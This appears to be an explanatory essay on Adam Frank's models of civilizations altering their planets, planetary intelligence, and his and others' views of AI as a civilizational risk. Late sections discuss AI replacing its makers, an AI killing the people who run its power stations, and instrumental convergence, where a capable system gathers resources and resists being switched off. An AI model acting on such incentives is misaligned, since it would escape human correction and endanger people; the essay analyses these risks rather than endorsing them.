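Let n be the population as a share of capacity, and let e be the warming divided by the tolerance (not the constant 2.718). Near capacity, growth is proportional to 1 − n and extra deaths are proportional to n × e². The two balance when n = 1/(1 + e²).

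| Warming | e | Share of capacity | People, if capacity is 20 billion | Carbon dioxide needed, starting from 284 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 K | 0.5 | 80% | 16 billion | about 530 ppm |
| 5 K | 1 | 50% | 10 billion | about 990 ppm |
| 10 K | 2 | 20% | 4 billion | about 3,460 ppm |

(The last column uses the paper's approximation that warming is 4 K times the natural logarithm of P/P₀.)

The population cannot stay at any of these levels. The fourth equation adds carbon dioxide and never removes it, so the planet keeps warming as long as anyone is alive, and the population falls from 80 percent to 50 and then towards 20. The 20 percent row exists only because burning fuel keeps raising births. Without that benefit, deaths exceed births at any population size once warming passes 5 K, and the population falls towards zero.

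Decline is therefore an assumption of the model. The civilization has no energy source except the fuel it burns, never runs out of that fuel, and does not respond to the changes it causes. Savitch and colleagues say they left out any response because they wanted to study how an anthropocene starts, not how a civilization manages one. They left out natural removal of carbon dioxide because they estimated that it takes around a million years. That is fair for the weathering of rock, but the Earth's oceans and plants take up about half of each year's emissions. Tuning C to the temperature record only masks the absence of this uptake from the model.

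The model calculates how large the population grows before it declines, how soon the decline begins, and how both depend on the planet. The most useful result is the effect of the starting carbon dioxide level, which follows from well-understood physics. It suggests that two civilizations could behave identically but face the problem centuries apart.

### Could a civilization avoid it?

A civilization that ran on nuclear power would still produce waste heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate what this heat does to an Earth-like planet. Humanity's waste heat comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases we have added. They find that if energy use grew by 1 percent a year, waste heat alone would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Solar power would delay this but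 not prevent it, because dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. For the same amount of power, perfectly black panels on an Earth-like planet add about 30 percent as much heat as a nuclear plant.

This supports Frank's second premise, but the danger comes from growth in energy use. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, a civilization that used ten times as much energy as ours, all of it nuclear, and then stopped growing would warm its planet by about 0.12 K. Feedbacks that the formula leaves out, such as extra water vapour, might double or triple that, but the problem would still be minor. If energy use grew by 1 percent a year from today's level, the warming would reach 6 K in a little over 600 years, and switching entirely to solar power would delay that by only about 120 years.

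Steady growth is a poor assumption over such periods. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) rejects even the 1 percent rate on statistical grounds. It also summarizes ten scenarios that Haqq-Misra and colleagues built for the Earth in 1,000 years. Three are stable with no growth, two have collapsed, one oscillates and four are still growing. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Luminosity and Mass as Limits to Growth*, give the energy use in each. In two scenarios, people deliberately keep their technology small and confined to the Earth; one uses about a twentieth of today's energy and the other about half. Only one of the ten passes the Type I level.

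A small technosphere is therefore at least a coherent possibility, where "technosphere" means all of a planet's technology taken as one system. The 2021 model can't be used against this possibility because it includes no natural removal of carbon dioxide. In that model, even a thousand people with coal fires would eventually ruin their planet, which is not true of the Earth.

In *The Grass of the Universe* (2025), the philosopher Lukáš Likavčan goes further, suggesting that successful technospheres "fold back into biospheres", taking in resources and giving off waste so much like living things that an outsider couldn't tell them apart. Drawing on the geologist Peter Haff, he argues that a technosphere lasts only if it solves its waste problem. He starts from the fact that we see no expanding civilizations. That could be because endless growth is unsustainable, but it would make equal sense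 if there were no civilizations to see. Likavčan presents the idea as speculation that still needs support from models like Frank's.

These alternatives mostly concern how an anthropocene ends. All ten scenarios begin with the Earth as it is today, and Likavčan's technosphere disrupts its planet before it folds back into the biosphere. *Strategies for Observing Technosignatures on Terrestrial Exoplanets* (2025) cautions that alien technospheres may have little or nothing in common with ours.

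To avoid the transition, a civilization would have to reach clean energy before it had burned much fuel, or stay small. On Earth, people burned wood and coal long before they could make a reactor or a solar panel, which supports Frank's view. The figures for land and phosphorus also support it, because they largely reflect farming, and eight billion people with perfectly clean energy would still alter their planet by growing food.

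It is hard to see how a large civilization could avoid an anthropocene in the broad sense of altering its planet. Whether it has one in the narrower sense, a change that cuts its growth short, depends on how much fuel it burns, how sensitive its planet is, and how soon it changes course. The 2021 model varies only the planet's sensitivity and the civilization's tolerance. Savitch and colleagues left wind power, solar power and changes in behaviour to later work.

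## From climate change to the risks of technology in general

*Light of the Stars* treats climate change as the test that a young civilization faces. Frank has since widened his focus to technology as a whole. In 2022 he, the astrobiologist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker proposed that intelligence can operate at the scale of a planet, and that a civilization needs this kind of intelligence to last. He now also names AI among the things that could end a civilization, though most of his writing about AI concerns a different danger.

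### Planetary intelligence

Groups as well as individuals can be intelligent. A colony of ants, for example, can pick the better of two nests even when most of its ants have visited only one. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker extend this idea to planets. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates across a whole planet and has become part of how the planet's systems work. Nobody has to be conscious of this knowledge. Frank said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the biosphere "in some sense, knows what is happening" because it reacts to changes.

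The proposal builds on the Gaia hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis, in which life keeps the Earth habitable by counteracting disturbances. If the planet warms, living things respond in ways that cool it. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker suggest five properties that a planet with this kind of intelligence should have:

- Emergence: the whole has properties that its parts lack.
- Networks: the parts affect one another through many connections.
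- Semantic information: the system uses information that matters to its survival.
- Adaptation: the parts change how they respond as conditions change.
- Autopoiesis: the system creates and maintains itself.

They then describe four stages in a planet's history.

| Stage | Example | Relation to the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Earth more than 2.5 billion years ago | Life is too sparse to regulate the planet |
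| Mature biosphere | Earth for roughly the last 540 million years, until industry | Life and the planet shape each other, which may keep the planet habitable |
| Immature technosphere | Earth today | Technology changes the planet without regard to what the civilization needs |
| Mature technosphere | None known | The civilization deliberately manages its effects so that it and the biosphere both last |

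The last two stages roughly match the hybrid planet and Class V in the 2017 classification, but that scheme ranks planets by free energy, while this one ranks them by knowledge.

A mature technosphere is mature mainly because it is autopoietic, meaning that it maintains itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" in the 1970s, and their standard example is the cell, whose membrane lets in the molecules that the cell uses to build the membrane. Our technology instead damages the climate in which we built it. "As of right now, I'd say we're not autopoietic," Frank told Fridman. He and his co-authors rank today's Earth below the Earth before industry because the technosphere does not yet sustain itself as the older biosphere did.

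They see a first sign of maturity in the treaty that protected the ozone layer, though they call it only a beginning because individual governments made the decisions. They also suggest that AI might help a civilization act on what it knows about its planet.

### Does maturity explain survival?

A stable climate would be poor evidence for planetary intelligence, because geological processes can stabilize a climate too. Warmth speeds up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. Frank described a similar case to Fridman. When ice covered nearly the whole Earth, carbon dioxide from volcanoes warmed the planet enough to melt the ice, which saved the biosphere. Life itself has not always maintained the conditions it needs, since cyanobacteria had earlier poisoned much of the life around them with oxygen.

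A better test would show that knowledge makes the difference. In 2018 the physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way to measure this:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V measures how well a system keeps itself in existence. V(actual) is its value when the system has its normal information about its surroundings, and V(scrambled) is its value when only that information has been randomized. If the difference, ΔV, is zero, the information was useless for survival. ΔV is positive for a bacterium swimming towards food.

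Nobody can scramble humanity's knowledge of the Earth to test whether it keeps the planet habitable, but the ozone treaty comes close to a natural test. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987. Without the chemistry, nobody would have had a reason to stop using them. This is good evidence that knowledge can keep a planet habitable, but much weaker evidence for what Frank and his co-authors are looking for, an intelligence beyond that of the chemists and governments.

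The claim that mature technospheres survive may also be circular. If a mature technosphere is defined as one that maintains the conditions for its own survival, the claim is true by definition and explains nothing. Researchers would have to measure maturity independently of survival and then test whether it predicts which civilizations last.

One candidate is the delay between damage and response. In the illustration of the 2018 model, damage on the sensitive planet runs away above 0.5. If the planet repairs 1 percent of its damage a year, F is 1, and the population stays close to what the damaged planet can support, damage takes about 38 years to rise from 0.3 to 0.5. A civilization that notices the problem at 0.3 will recover if it switches to perfectly clean energy within those 38 years, but not if it takes 40. An observer could measure this delay before knowing the outcome. Countries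 agreed on a treaty 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the Earth, and 130 years later people are still emitting it.

Used this way, the concept of planetary intelligence adds a civilization that learns, which the 2018 and 2021 models lack. So far, though, it provides only the terms for building such a model, and Frank's group would still have to supply the numbers.

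### What Frank has said about AI

Frank's longest-standing worry is that AI will lead people to misunderstand themselves. In a 2017 NPR essay, *Should You Leave Grandma With The Robot?*, he wrote that this scared him "more than robot overlords". He had just heard a lecture by Rana el Kaliouby, the head of Affectiva, a company whose software infers people's emotions from their facial muscles. Possible uses included robot companions for lonely old people and television shows that change to suit each viewer's mood. Frank objected that a face is not an emotion, and that once a profitable technology treats emotions as data, people may come to value only the data. He added that a robot companion would let us avoid asking why we leave so many old people alone.

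NBC News published a second version of the argument on September 5, 2018. Frank's website gives the headline as "AI Might Not Kill Us, But It Will Make Us Excruciatingly Boring", and a blog later reposted the text as *AI Might Not Kill Humans* (2019). Boredom comes up only in the headline. In the essay, Frank fears "unconscious machines destined to make us less human" by fitting our lives to their algorithms. He blames the computational theory of mind, the view that a mind is software running on a brain. He grants that AI could help with climate change and health care, and argues that a society can reject a technology before it becomes part of daily life.

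By 2023 chatbots had made the subject urgent. WXXI News' *Astrophysicist Adam Frank on the nature of intelligence* (2023), which announces a radio discussion, quotes Frank as saying of early researchers' hopes to build machines that thought like people, "That is not what happened." In a column for Big Think the same year, he opposed a pause in AI research but favoured a pause in releasing AI to the public. This fits his view of the danger, because if the harm comes from how people live with a technology, holding back its release prevents the harm while research continues. Delaying release would not help against a system that was already dangerous in the laboratory.

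On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Frank explained why L, the average lifetime of a civilization, matters so much. He said we are "staring at multiple guns pointing at us" and listed nuclear war, climate change and AI. Later he named AI again as something to get through before people can settle the solar system. He didn't explain in either passage how AI would end a civilization. His earlier essays don't explain this either, because a civilization whose members lead the flattened lives they describe could still last a very long time.

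### Organisms and machines

Frank explains the philosophy behind his doubts in two later essays. In *Why Science Hasn't Solved Consciousness (Yet)*, he argues that scientists routinely mistake their abstractions for the experience they started from, such as when they treat temperature as more real than feeling hot. He thinks equating intelligence with computation is the same mistake, and that it "poses real dangers" as AI spreads. But he doesn't rule out machine experience, and he hopes research on how organisms use information will help explain how experience, "or something like it", could appear in silicon.

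Frank's other essay, *Why organisms are more than machines*, goes further. It draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who in 1966 imagined a god that knows the position and speed of every atom. Jonas argued that this god could not tell a living body from a fresh corpse, because life is an activity and no list of positions captures it. An organism constantly rebuilds itself from the matter passing through it, so it always needs something from the world and has at least one purpose, to stay alive. Frank adds that only living things indisputably display intelligence, so anyone who doesn't understand life is probably missing something about intelligence too. He thinks claims that superintelligence is near conflict with Jonas's analysis.

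Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called this a good article but judged that "ultimately the argument is not successful". He gave no reasons, but some are easy to find. All known examples of intelligence are alive, but this doesn't show that intelligence requires life. Before people built balloons, all known examples of powered or controlled flight were alive too. Frank also cites the biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed to have proved that no computer can fully simulate a metabolism. Other researchers dispute the proof, and in 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a computable version of the closed loop that Rosen thought impossible to compute. Even if Rosen was right, computers can do many things without simulating a metabolism.

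The biologist Michael Levin, whose work on simple organisms Frank cites with approval, takes a middle position. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he argues that patients are better served by an orthopaedic surgeon who sees the body as a machine, but by a psychotherapist who doesn't. On this view, calling an organism a machine is useful for some purposes and not for others, so the label doesn't settle what organisms or computers can do.

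Frank returned to the subject on WXXI's *Connections* on October 5, 2026. Dawson, Mack and Williams (2026) announced the broadcast in *Coming up*, under a headline about an astrobiologist who "doubts AI’s capacity to think". They wrote that he finds most conversations about AI misguided and would suggest a better focus, but they did not give his reasons or say what that focus was.

### Thinking and doing

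The following month, AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem," *Understanding AI*, November 2026). He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis," November 2026).

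Someone who agrees with Frank can say that Claude did this without thinking, but the proof is correct either way. Whether AI thinks is a separate question from what it can do. The proof shows that Jonas's analysis is a poor guide to what machines will achieve, though it doesn't refute Jonas, who was writing about life and experience.

Something can also be dangerous without having purposes. A virus has no metabolism of its own, so by Jonas's standard it has no purposes and no inner life, yet smallpox killed some 300 million people in the 20th century. If Frank is right that only organisms have purposes, we needn't fear that a machine will want to survive for its own sake. But a chess program defends its king without wanting anything, and a more capable system could likewise protect whatever goal its makers had given it.

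How an AI system reaches its answers still matters to anyone supervising it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that AI systems learn and reason in a way that is "really different from the way humans do it". If so, people can't safely predict a system's mistakes by imagining what a person would do. That makes the risk harder to judge, but no smaller, and is a reason to study how AI systems reason.

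### AI as a Great Filter

The astronomer Michael Garrett links AI to L, which Frank did not do. In *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024), he proposes that AI is Robin Hanson's Great Filter. AI improves quickly because it mostly needs data and computing power, while settling other planets is slow because it is limited by energy, materials and human bodies. A civilization will therefore build AI that surpasses it while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can destroy it. Garrett concludes that L is typically less than 200 years.

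Searches for other civilizations have found nothing, but they have covered very little of the space to search. Frank told Fridman about a study in which the astronomer Jason Wright and his students added up all the searches so far. If that space were an ocean, astronomers would have examined about a hot tub of it. Finding nothing is therefore consistent with an L of 200 years, since civilizations that brief would rarely overlap, but also with a much longer L.

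A second problem is that an AI that replaced its makers could spread and be visible. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, raised this objection in 2010. Such an AI would be a disaster for its makers but not a filter, because a technological civilization of some kind would still exist. Frank's group has simulated probes that travel between stars below the speed of light, and found that they cross the galaxy quickly by astronomical standards. But if civilizations have limited lifetimes, the simulations leave large regions empty for millions of years, so the fact that we see no sign of such AIs doesn't entirely rule them out.

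Garrett's filter can withstand this objection if AI does not outlast its makers. Two countries might destroy each other with weapons that AI controls, or an AI might kill the people who run the power stations it depends on. Both are possible, but both require an AI that is capable enough to end a civilization yet too limited to continue without it.

It also has to happen nearly everywhere, because L is an average. Suppose civilizations that survive AI last a million years. If one in 5,000 survives, those survivors alone bring the average up to 200 years. So an L below 200 requires AI to destroy more than 99.98 percent of civilizations, unless something else destroys the survivors soon afterwards.

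Garrett recommends regulating AI and settling other planets quickly. Humanity has had radio technology for over a century, so by Garrett's estimate we have less than a hundred years left. Frank doubts that settling other planets would work in time. He told Fridman that a self-sufficient base on Mars is two to three centuries away, and that a colony founded sooner would not survive a full nuclear war on Earth.

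### Walker's view of AI as life

Sara Walker shares Frank's interest in life as a planetary process but draws a very different conclusion about AI. In *AI Is Life* (2023), an essay for the magazine Noema, she argues that technology comes out of the same evolutionary history as cells and people. A language model could not appear on a dead planet, because it took billions of years of biological evolution, followed by language, writing and computers, to produce one. For Walker, life is this whole lineage of things that can exist only because earlier things made them possible, and AI is its latest product.

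Frank and Walker use "life" to answer different questions, so their views conflict less than they seem to. Frank asks whether a system maintains itself, while Walker asks what history produced it. A chatbot and a screwdriver both fail Frank's test and pass Walker's, so her argument doesn't show that AI thinks or feels.

The difference matters most if AI replaces its makers. On Walker's view, the planet's life would continue in another form. Frank's test might eventually lead to the same conclusion. He writes that only living systems are autopoietic "as of today", but machines that mined their own metals, built their own factories and repaired themselves would arguably be autopoietic too. If they also looked after the biosphere, their planet could have a mature technosphere with none of its original builders left. Whether the civilization had survived would depend on whether the machines counted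 as its members. This question doesn't arise in the climate models, because in them a civilization lasts exactly as long as its population does.

### Does the climate argument carry over?

Several dangers can be combined in one equation. If each gives a civilization a constant yearly chance of ending, and the dangers are independent and small, then

1/L = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the yearly risks from climate change, nuclear war and AI. If the first two were 0.1 percent each and the third 0.3 percent, L would be 200 years. These figures are made up, and for AI nobody can do much better.

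For climate change, physics supplies a good part of the answer. Carbon dioxide traps heat on Venus as it does on Earth, and Savitch and colleagues could calculate how much a planet warms as the gas builds up. How a society reacts to the warming is much less certain. The argument about AI lacks this physical basis. Researchers have formulas for how a language model's errors decrease with more data and computing power, but no known law connects that performance to the death of a civilization. AI does use energy and produce waste heat, so Frank's original argument applies to it in that respect, as it does to any other industry.

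The nearest thing to a general law is instrumental convergence, an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed. A capable system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because more resources would make the goal easier to reach and being switched off would make it harder. This would be true on any planet, whether or not the system felt anything. The argument is serious and as general as Frank could want, but it only describes an incentive. How strongly a real system acts on that incentive depends on how its makers trained it and how much power they gave it. The argument also provides no equivalent of γ, the ratio that determines how large a population grows before warming stops it, and no way to predict when a catastrophe would happen.

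The lesson about delay is the part of Frank's work that best applies to other technologies. In the 2018 model, a civilization can switch to clean energy and still collapse because it waited too long. Something similar could happen with AI if people come to depend on systems they don't understand, or if AI speeds up its own development faster than they can learn to control it. This would resemble the runaway term in the climate illustration. Astronomers and climate scientists can estimate the strength of that term for a planet from the behaviour of ice, water and carbon dioxide, but nobody yet knows what to measure for AI.
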